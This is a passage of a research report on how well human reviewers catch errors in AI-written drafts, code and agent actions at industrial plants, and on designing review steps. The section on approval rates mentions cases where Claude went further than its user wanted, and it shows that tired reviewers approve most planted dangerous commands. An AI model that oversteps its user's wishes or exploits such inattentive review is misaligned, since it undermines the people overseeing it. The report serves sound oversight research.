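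It is difficult to measure how often operators follow a trusted aid the first time it is wrong, because each operator can be tested only once before learning that the aid can fail. A simulator study with 20 operators therefore gives only 20 observations of the first failure, however long it runs. If 5 of the 20 followed the wrong advice, the estimate would be 25 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. Such a study can show that operators sometimes follow wrong advice, but a plant could not use it to predict the number of accidents.

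Inspection results can't fill this gap either. The Siemens workers overruled most wrong verdicts, but they already had the image of the board in front of them and only had to look more closely. A process operator has to call up another screen or telephone someone in the field, with less time and often with other alarms sounding. The Siemens workers' 86 to 97 per cent is probably close to the best that can be expected in a plant.

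### From a test to a working plant

Most participants in the studies of inspectors did the job for a living, which largely answers a common objection to psychological experiments. Dewis and colleagues instead tested members of the public, so their experiment is better evidence for why people miss rare targets than for how many a trained inspector would miss.

A bigger weakness is that the tests are short. The Siemens workers inspected boards for at most 35 minutes, whereas an inspector in a plant may do the same work for months. One contributor to See and colleagues recommends limiting continuous visual inspection to two hours because attention declines. The Sandia inspectors described their daily work as more demanding than the test. Short tests therefore probably overstate catch rates at the end of a long shift.

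Being part of a study may also change how carefully people work. The FAA's inspectors knew they were being filmed and that there were cracks to find, which may have made them more careful. But nobody would fly in the aircraft afterwards, so some of them may have been less thorough. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

Artificial defects can make inspectors look worse than they are. The inspector who did worst at the rivets found 12 of the 13 obvious flaws on the aircraft itself, one of the best results in the group. The FAA suspects that the cracks in the test panels did not look the way he expected. A plant that tests its reviewers with seeded errors could also underestimate them if those errors don't resemble the ones its AI tool produces.

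The size of a defect also mattered less on the aircraft than on the panels. Inspectors were clearly more likely to find longer cracks at the rivets, but length explained very little about which of the varied cracks in the aircraft they found. A crack's location and surroundings probably mattered more. A catch rate measured on one kind of defect in one place is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate for another kind.

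These limits affect the plant's tools to different degrees. The studies' results apply fairly directly to the inspector who reviews the defect camera's rejects, because she does much the same work as the people studied. The reviewer of maintenance drafts has a different task because an error in a draft, unlike a crack in a part, may not be visible. Nothing on the page of record 0417, for example, showed that the torque was out of date.

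## How well people catch errors in AI-written text, calculations and code

Someone reviewing an AI-written maintenance draft usually has no correct version to compare it with, whereas an inspector looking for a scratch can compare the part with a good one. To notice that a torque of 300 N·m is wrong, the reviewer has to remember the right value, find it in the current manual or work it out, which is part of the work the assistant was meant to save.

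Checking a calculation shows the problem clearly. Suppose an assistant works out the torque for a 16-millimetre bolt that should clamp two flanges with a force of 70,000 newtons. Engineers often use the formula

*T* = *K* × *F* × *d*

where *F* is the clamping force, *d* the bolt's diameter in metres and *K* a factor for friction. The assistant takes *K* = 0.2, a common value for dry bolts, and gets 224 N·m. A reviewer who repeats the arithmetic also gets 224. But this crew greases its bolts, which lowers *K* to about 0.15, and the same torque then clamps with about 93,000 newtons, a third more than intended. The reviewer can find the error only if she knows about the grease.

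Code can hide the same kind of error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test that includes a function for deciding when an aircraft is due for maintenance. Maintenance should be due when either the flying hours or the number of cycles reaches a limit, but the planted error requires both. The function still runs, and nothing in the code shows the correct rule. The reviewers were language models, and they found anywhere from none to all of such errors, depending on how much outside knowledge an error required. These rates are very rough because each experiment used only five functions. A person who doesn't know the rule is no better placed to catch the error.

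Fluent wording makes errors in AI-written text harder to catch. A misspelt valve name or skipped step number in a tired colleague's procedure may prompt the reviewer to check the rest more carefully, but a language model phrases a wrong step as smoothly as a right one. Something similar seems to hold for code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that AI-generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The AI's code also contained more unused parts and leftover debugging, but these signs of carelessness don't help much when code is tidy and does the wrong thing. Khomh (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, lists such functional bugs as one of the two kinds that researchers report most often.

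### Judging an assistant that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge an assistant that knows more than they do. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or Lojban (an invented language). Participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75 per cent.

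In the first experiment, 192 people from an online platform each answered four questions, one of which the model had got wrong when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants made their own guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's answers. The paired arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, people who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong.

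Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 38 per cent. This figure overstates how often they caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model happened to argue for the right answer this time. In 12 more, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently clicked the wrong button. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the model's errors, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

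The published figures also imply that participants ended up wrong or undecided on about 18 per cent of the questions that the model had got right, which is why their total fell below the model's. That total treats failing to accept a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. A validation gate should not, because stopping a good draft delays work, while passing a faulty one may cause a technician to lose a hand. If 50 of 1,000 drafts were faulty, a reviewer with these participants' rates would stop 19 of the faulty drafts and 171 of the good ones. She would be right less often than someone who approved everything, but the plant would be safer because she had stopped those 19 faulty drafts.

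The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, now an old model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to help.

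After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even where it was wrong. Good research should, on average, lower people's confidence in wrong answers, although one person may happen to find only pages that support one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. A reviewer who confirms four harmless steps of a procedure may likewise become more confident in the fifth without checking it. Weak research skills could also have contributed, because the subjects were hard for outsiders.

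Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and the worst two scored 50 and 58. This group was small and not randomly assigned, but the results suggest that seeing an assistant's answer moves people's accuracy closer to the assistant's, which helps weak reviewers and may hold back strong ones.

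### Copying slips and errors of meaning

Participants in these experiments had to judge whole arguments. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller task that is closer to checking a parts list. In this randomised experiment, 2,784 online workers each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had one figure beside it, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

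| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure does not fit the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, so workers could have looked them up. Another table showed a correct figure, but workers needed specialist knowledge of emissions accounting to recognise that it was correct, and only 21 per cent accepted it.

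Automated checks are good at finding copying slips, which are also the errors that people find most easily. Suppose that 30 of a plant's 50 faulty drafts contain copying slips and 20 contain errors of meaning, and that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the slips and 30 per cent of the errors of meaning. Without software, she catches 30 of the 50, or 60 per cent. If software removes all the slips first, she catches 6 of the remaining 20, or 30 per cent, although she reads as well as before. The number of errors that escape still falls from 20 to 14. Her catch rate could fall further if she pays less attention because errors have become rarer.

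Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right value. The extra step led workers to miss more of the wrong figures but reject fewer of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

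If escaped errors are more dangerous to a plant than false alarms, a reviewer who becomes reluctant to reject anything does more harm, even if their accuracy is unchanged. The software described earlier, which requires written notes for a rejection but not for an approval, may make engineers reluctant in this way, though nobody in this experiment was checking work for which they were responsible.

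Some of the results are evidence against simple automation bias. Half of the workers saw three correct figures first and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no clear difference to how they judged the remaining seven, so three correct answers were not enough to make people less careful. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than enthusiasts did, but fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes, and other traits that go with scepticism may explain the difference.

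Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and the same on those they misjudged, so time spent was a poor guide to accuracy.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide the best field data on approval because they request permission so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can request approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent.

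An approval rate alone, like the edit rate for drafts, can't show whether anyone reads the requests. The hypothetical reviewers below each see 1,000 commands and approve 970.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands | Dangerous ones stopped | Harmless ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every command and judges it correctly | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects 3 per cent at random without reading | 30 | 1 | 29 |
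| Reads carefully and stops anything doubtful | 1 | 1 | 29 |

An approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If people approve a share *a* of all requests and a share *b* is dangerous, they can't have caught more than (1 − *a*) / *b* of the dangerous ones. For example, if they approve 97 per cent of requests and 10 per cent are dangerous, they caught at most 30 per cent of the dangerous ones, so the review must be poor. At the same approval rate, they could have caught every dangerous request if 3 per cent or fewer were dangerous, so the approval rate doesn't show how carefully they reviewed.

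The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a proposal interests them. But the 39 per cent isn't a catch rate either, because users may reject a sound plan when they change their minds. Many users also set up rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance, and those commands never appear among the requests.

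Anthropic had a research firm test whether people catch dangerous commands. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

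Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked. If they had reviewed every command after the automated check, the two together would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

This is a company's study in support of its own product. The setting probably made the testers careless, because a wrong approval in a test environment could not damage anything they cared about. The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. The software's 89 per cent result may not carry over to ordinary use either. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

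A plant reviewer who spends six minutes on each draft reaches her fiftieth after five hours, whereas a programmer may pass 50 requests in a single session. Anthropic's test can't show whether the decline would be weaker for her, because each draft demands some reading, or stronger, because five hours of reading is tiring.

### Do experts do better?

So far the evidence looks bleak for human review, but it comes from people working outside their own field or with little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, asked why experiments with AI advice disagree about automation bias. By their count, nine studies found it and four did not. They sorted the studies by who took part:

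- Five studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two tested people with expert training on work that was not theirs. Medical students, for example, labelled articles by topic. Both studies found the bias.
- Three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of it.
- The four studies that found little or no bias all used experts on tasks from their own work.

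The first three groups add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Most of those that found the bias involved predictions, which are harder to verify than statements about the present.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, so its results are broader but less specific than those of single experiments. The researchers measured differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points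 out that the second average combines opposite results. People with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The pattern held. People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each step. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which fits the survey, though the researchers treat such comparisons as exploratory.

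Neither meta-analysis measures catch rates. People working with an AI can score worse than the AI alone because they overrule correct advice, as they did in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. That mistake does less harm at a validation gate than in an exam. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research has neglected how people learn which sources to trust when they find out the right answer after each case, and so underestimates what people and AI could achieve together. A reviewer who hears which of her approved repairs leaked might improve in a way that a one-hour experiment cannot show.

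### Expertise, incentives or difficulty

Bonuses for accuracy explain little of the disagreement. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect in the emissions experiment, and the chance of earning £6 made no difference to the people who questioned the model. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the later participants earned an extra 15 dollars for every correct answer. Those without the research list still scored 74 per cent, the same as earlier participants without the bonus, and people still grew more confident in wrong answers. The instructions had also changed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bonus. None of these experiments reproduced the responsibility of an engineer whose signature sends a colleague into a pump housing, and a bonus is a poor substitute for it.

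The difficulty of spotting an error explains much more. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82 per cent of the errors they could see by glancing at the table and 31 per cent of those that required understanding a definition. The same workers checked both kinds within a few minutes and on the same pay, so neither their motivation nor their general ability can account for the gap.

That makes difficulty hard to separate from expertise, since the definition that puzzles an online worker is routine for an emissions accountant. Expertise appears to help when it covers the particular error. General training was not enough for the medical students who labelled articles. Specialists can also miss errors in their own field. The radiologists in the heat-map study overruled only about half of the AI's wrong verdicts on chest X-rays, though the X-rays were hard even for radiologists to judge.

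Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the length may not have caused the wrong answers. Successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If so, their advantage came from knowledge the model lacked, and it shrinks as models acquire more. In a plant, some of that knowledge, such as which crew greases the bolts, is local and appears in no training data.

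The disagreement is therefore best explained by whether the reviewer could have worked out the right answer without the tool. This also explains the split in the 2024 meta-analysis, where people added value when they were better at the task than the AI. But it can't explain why testers failed to catch the planted commands, which were supposed to be obviously dangerous. Most of those testers probably failed because they had stopped reading, so knowing more would not have helped them.

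Few experiments distinguish reviewers who were misled by the AI from those who would have been wrong without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, did so by having participants give estimates both with and without the AI. It counted automation bias only where the independent estimate was right and both the AI and the assisted estimate were wrong. The experiments with emissions figures and planted commands had no such independent judgement, so they show how many errors reviewers missed but not how many of those misses the AI's advice caused.

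### Hardly any evidence from practising engineers

The three main experiments on reviewing AI output tested online workers, freelancers and paid software testers, not practising industrial engineers. In a review of the wider research, Ziadeh and Knoche found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the experts for whom the system was meant, and the examples they give are mostly clinicians and teachers. The Siemens employees who inspected circuit boards come closest to a plant's own staff, but they judged pictures.

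These results therefore don't show what share of errors an engineer would catch when checking a generated calculation, maintenance procedure or controller program. But the 90 per cent catch rate in the example of the 1,000 drafts looks optimistic, because people caught only 82 per cent of mistyped digits even with the source on the same screen.

Engineers might do better than these participants because they know the equipment and are responsible for the result. They might also do worse, because errors in a plant's drafts are probably much rarer than in the experiments, and rare errors are easier to miss. More than half of the figures were wrong in the scored part of the emissions experiment, and a quarter of the answers were wrong in the experiments on confirmation bias.

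## Designing the review step so that reviewers catch more errors

A reviewer may pass a faulty draft because it looks fine to her, in which case she needs better information. She may also pass it despite having doubts, because she wants stronger evidence before she holds up a job. The plant then has to make it easier for her to say no.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect signals in background noise, has a separate measure for each of these two problems. It assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong, and that faulty drafts give a stronger impression on average. She rejects a draft when the impression passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and good drafts. Her criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold.

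*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of faulty drafts and wrongly marks 10 per cent of good ones has

*d′* = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80

If the reviewer couldn't tell faulty drafts from good ones at all, *d′* would be 0. A positive *c* means she leans towards accepting drafts.

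| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 0.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Average | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Well informed | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |

The lenient, average and strict reviewers are equally good at telling faulty drafts from good ones. A warning to be careful might turn the lenient reviewer into a strict one, but she would then hold up three good drafts in ten. The well-informed reviewer catches as many errors as the strict one, with a third of the false alarms.

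A reviewer can have a high criterion because she never noticed the errors, rather than because she had doubts and ignored them. If the average reviewer read only half of the drafts and approved the rest, she would catch 35 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly stop 5 per cent of the good ones. Her *d′* would fall to 1.3 and her *c* would rise to 1.0, so skipping drafts would look partly like leniency. The FAA's inspectors also had a *c* of about 1.0 for cracks at rivets, and the films suggest that they never noticed many of the cracks they missed.

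The formula cannot be used when a score is 0 or 100 per cent, because *z* is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measures how well people recognise AI teammates, and uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, ten errors caught out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95 per cent.

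Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight depends on reliable error detection, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the tendency to report errors. They also count unfair outputs as errors, so someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, two reviewers at a plant may disagree about whether a missing pressure check is an error until someone writes down what a complete isolation includes. The paper is theoretical, so it helps to sort the design choices but doesn't measure how much each one helps.

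### How strict a reviewer should be

If a plant knows the base rate of errors, the reviewer's sensitivity and the costs of her mistakes, it can calculate the best criterion, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. In a simple version that counts only the costs of mistakes,

*β* = (good drafts / faulty drafts) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of an escaped error)

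*c* = ln *β* / *d′*

For the average reviewer, with 50 faulty drafts in 1,000, this gives the following results.

| An escaped error costs as much as | Faulty drafts she should stop | Good drafts she should stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 needless rejections | 18 of 50 | 15 of 950 |
| 20 needless rejections | 41 of 50 | 181 of 950 |
| 100 needless rejections | 48 of 50 | 481 of 950 |

Real reviewers don't calculate their decisions this way, but the last row shows why strictness alone is a poor remedy. When errors are very dangerous, the average reviewer would have to stop half of the good drafts. The well-informed reviewer could stop slightly more of the faulty drafts and only about 250 good ones.

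The best threshold also depends on what the automated checks found. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person helped by a classifier should use two criteria, one for items it has flagged and one for the rest. In the earlier example, 24 per cent of flagged drafts were faulty, compared with 2.3 per cent of unflagged drafts. A slight doubt is therefore a better reason to stop a flagged draft than an unflagged one.

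### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a reviewer makes her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't sway that initial judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested a related idea with 290 people recruited online. Participants decided whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4 had produced the AI's answers in advance, and 70 per cent of them were right.

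Some participants had no help. Others received a recommendation, which came alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but the three that received recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than the unaided group did. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, and the drop was largest when recommendations came with explanations. The group that explored evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to the unaided group's, but its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

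This is evidence that a recommendation can change how people judge even when their accuracy stays the same. It doesn't show that reviewers would approve more faulty drafts, because reporting a theme differs from approving an AI's work. The unaided participants were also reluctant to report themes, so a lower threshold for reporting could have corrected some of their mistakes. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against the shift, but their participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about engineers.

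In behavioralengineer's *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a practitioner recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and describes this as the cheapest change in one redesign of a review process. But for a whole maintenance procedure, the reviewer would have to write her own version first. She can instead look up the few safety-critical values before she sees the draft. This should improve her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell errors from correct content, if it makes her consult evidence she would otherwise have skipped. If she only guesses the values, at best it keeps the draft from shifting her criterion, meaning how readily she flags something as an error.

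### Showing the source beside each claim

If the relevant passage of the manual is next to each step, the reviewer can spot a copying error without searching for the page. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the screen layout both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

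Even so, workers in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that they needed a definition to detect, although the definition was on the same screen. For record 0417, the source display was misleading because its link led to the outdated page.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives three preconditions for monitoring: the right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For the pump's torque, the software should therefore find the current page through the document register instead of relying on the assistant's citation. It should show the warning "revision C, superseded" beside the torque rather than at the bottom of the screen. To interpret the warning, the reviewer has to know that a new revision can mean a weaker bolt. A source display that meets these conditions improves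 sensitivity, but only for errors that the source can reveal.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations have mixed effects. Heat maps raised the Siemens workers' *d′* from about 2.6 to 4.1, calculated from the group averages, but raised the radiologists' only from about 1.8 to 2.0. In Benk and Miller's experiment, explanations shifted the criterion without improving sensitivity.

The difference probably depends on whether people can check the explanation, as the Siemens workers could by looking at the highlighted spot. If an assistant says that 300 N·m is the standard torque for this type of joint, the draft becomes more convincing but no easier to check. A plant should therefore prefer explanations that point to a page, a reading or a calculation that the reviewer can examine.

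A confidence score adds information only if faulty drafts tend to receive lower scores. Suppose a plant checks its past drafts and finds that 3 per cent of those scored above 90 were faulty, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. The plant should then hide the score from reviewers, because it barely separates faulty drafts from sound ones and a reviewer who trusts it will accept high-scoring drafts more readily.

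### Checklists that ask for a measurement

The review form should ask the reviewer to fill in "torque in the current manual: ___ N·m, revision ___" instead of ticking "torque checked", because she can tick a box without opening the manual. The software should hide the draft's torque value until she has entered her own, so that she can't copy it.

Such fields replace a general instruction to be careful with a specific comparison, which should help reviewers tell wrong values from right ones for the items on the list. They don't help with errors that the list doesn't cover, and may even draw attention away from them. Reviewers are also more likely to fill in the fields mechanically when the list is long. A list of three or four values that could injure someone if wrong is a better start than a list of thirty that includes formatting details.

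Reviewers' errors also depend on which decision requires extra work. In the emissions experiment, workers who had to supply the right value when they rejected a figure missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, which is consistent with a shift in criterion. A plant that wants reviewers to reject doubtful drafts should require the measurements before approval and allow rejection with one click and a short reason.

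### A second reviewer

If two average reviewers each catch 70 per cent of faulty drafts, wrongly mark 10 per cent of good ones, and make their mistakes independently, their joint result depends on how the plant combines their decisions.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Either of two can stop a draft | 91% | 19% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
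| Both must object | 49% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Adding a second reviewer raises sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct output, whether the plant rejects an output after one objection or requires two. That rule also sets the criterion, which is how readily outputs are rejected, so a plant that requires two objections would catch fewer errors than it would with one reviewer.

In practice, two reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. If both compare a draft with the same outdated page, both will miss a wrong torque value. Experiments on shared inspection suggest that people may also work less hard when someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would feel less responsible because of the other. They called for clearer roles.

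It therefore makes sense to have the two reviewers check different things. An engineer can compare the draft with the manual, and a technician who knows the pump can check whether it fits the equipment and the crew's habits. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own. This takes more work than a second signature, so a plant might reserve it for the most dangerous jobs.

### How many alerts one person can handle

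Control room staff have long dealt with too many alerts. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's safety regulator, HSE.

The usual limits come from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets for one operator:

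| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time with more alarms than the operator can handle | under 1% | over 2.5% |

About 80 per cent of alarms should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. The average of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the argument that an operator needs about that long to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover.

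Many plants far exceed these alarm targets. The Energy Institute (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. A paper published by Honeywell (2005) calls the recommendations aggressive and says that someone needs to confirm that plants can meet them. The magazine Chemical Engineering cites a more generous maximum of 12 alarms an hour and adds that the published targets need more research on human performance. The targets are reasonable starting points, but not measured limits of human attention. EEMUA has issued a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which a plant should consult before adopting older figures.

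AI alerts share this allowance with ordinary alarms. If a model checks 200 machines once an hour and raises a false alert in 1 per cent of checks, it produces 48 false alerts a day, a third of the allowance of 144. At 3 per cent, false alerts alone would use up the whole allowance.

One way to reduce alerts is to route less urgent findings elsewhere. For example, a forecast that leaves 30 days for a repair belongs in the maintenance planner's work list, where it can wait until morning. HSE's principles also require every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it. Instead of "Anomaly score 0.83 on P-204", which defines no response, an alert could read "Check the bearing temperature on P-204 and switch to the standby pump if it exceeds 80 °C". This meets the requirement if the operator has time to do both before the bearing seizes.

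Slaugenhaupt argues in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that effective alarms depend on making the right choices, not on a specific number. Ten relevant alerts can indeed be more useful than a single meaningless one, but a plant still needs to set an alarm rate at which someone must act. In one example, from an article hosted by Emerson, a supplier of control systems, action is required at more than 18 alarms an hour.

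The argument behind the figure of one alarm per ten minutes also applies to draft reviews, though the figure itself does not transfer directly. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, a reviewer can complete three an hour. Continuous work should also have a limit. The two hours suggested for visual inspection is a sensible first guess, though it does not come from document review. Overload probably lowers sensitivity, because people look at less of the evidence. It may also raise the criterion, since approving drafts is the quickest way to empty a queue.

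### Authority and time to reject

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can weaken, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. A better review screen helps mainly with knowledge. A reviewer who can only comment on a draft that the planner releases anyway lacks the power to change the result, however good her screen is.

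Authority affects a reviewer's criterion, not her ability to recognise a wrong torque, by reducing the consequences she faces for rejecting a draft. For the plant, an escaped error may be 100 times as bad as a needless rejection. But each rejection may bring her an argument with the production manager, while the error may surface months later in someone else's work. If she therefore treats an escaped error as only twice as bad, she stops 18 of 50 faulty drafts instead of 48, by the earlier calculation. Productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, which Gaube and colleagues warn against, also discourage rejections.

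More time can improve reviewers' sensitivity to errors if they use it to consult evidence. It also helps to have an approved older procedure ready, so that the job can go ahead without the draft. A rejection then delays the work by minutes, and the reviewer has less reason to approve a doubtful draft.

Reviewers with the authority to change outputs can also make them worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that people sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. For example, a reviewer might change a correct torque of 210 N·m to the 300 N·m she remembers from the old manual, and the wrong value would then pass review. Reviewers' edits should therefore go through the same automated checks as the assistant's draft, and a colleague should confirm any change to a safety value.

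The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on the outcome. By that standard, a signature on every draft does not show that the oversight is effective.

### What the job needs beyond the screen

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people what they would need to oversee AI well. They held workshops with four groups of three computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom had graded student tests before. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

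Most reviewers began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They soon found this impossible and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. They later preferred to focus on cases where they could make a difference, such as students the AI had placed just below the pass mark.

The groups then designed their own screens on paper. Two left out the button for accepting individual grades because it tempted them to regrade everything, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants also added ways to sort the answers, for example by the AI's confidence, and reminders to take a break or stop after a certain time. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on job satisfaction to derive twelve considerations, including a clear role, feedback on results, contact with colleagues and a manageable workload.

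The workshops show what reviewers may find difficult, but nobody tested whether the paper screens would help them catch more errors. Some suggestions also conflict with safety. Leaving out the accept button makes sense if grades can be used without review, but a procedure for opening a pressurised pump needs explicit approval. For such a job, redoing part of the AI's work is worth the reviewer's time. One group wanted to discuss the grades with a chatbot that had a human-like name, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias.

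Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who watch for patterns and change the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts. In the pump example, a reviewer who corrected the torque would make that one job safe, but the assistant would keep using the old manual. She also needs a way to report the outdated index to an engineer who can update it and, if necessary, suspend the assistant.

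The framework came out of a 2025 seminar. Its developers applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which helped them find gaps in responsibilities. These exercises do not show that plants with all three layers let fewer errors through. Reviewers should also keep writing some procedures themselves so that they don't lose their skills, a concern Gaube and colleagues share with CISA.

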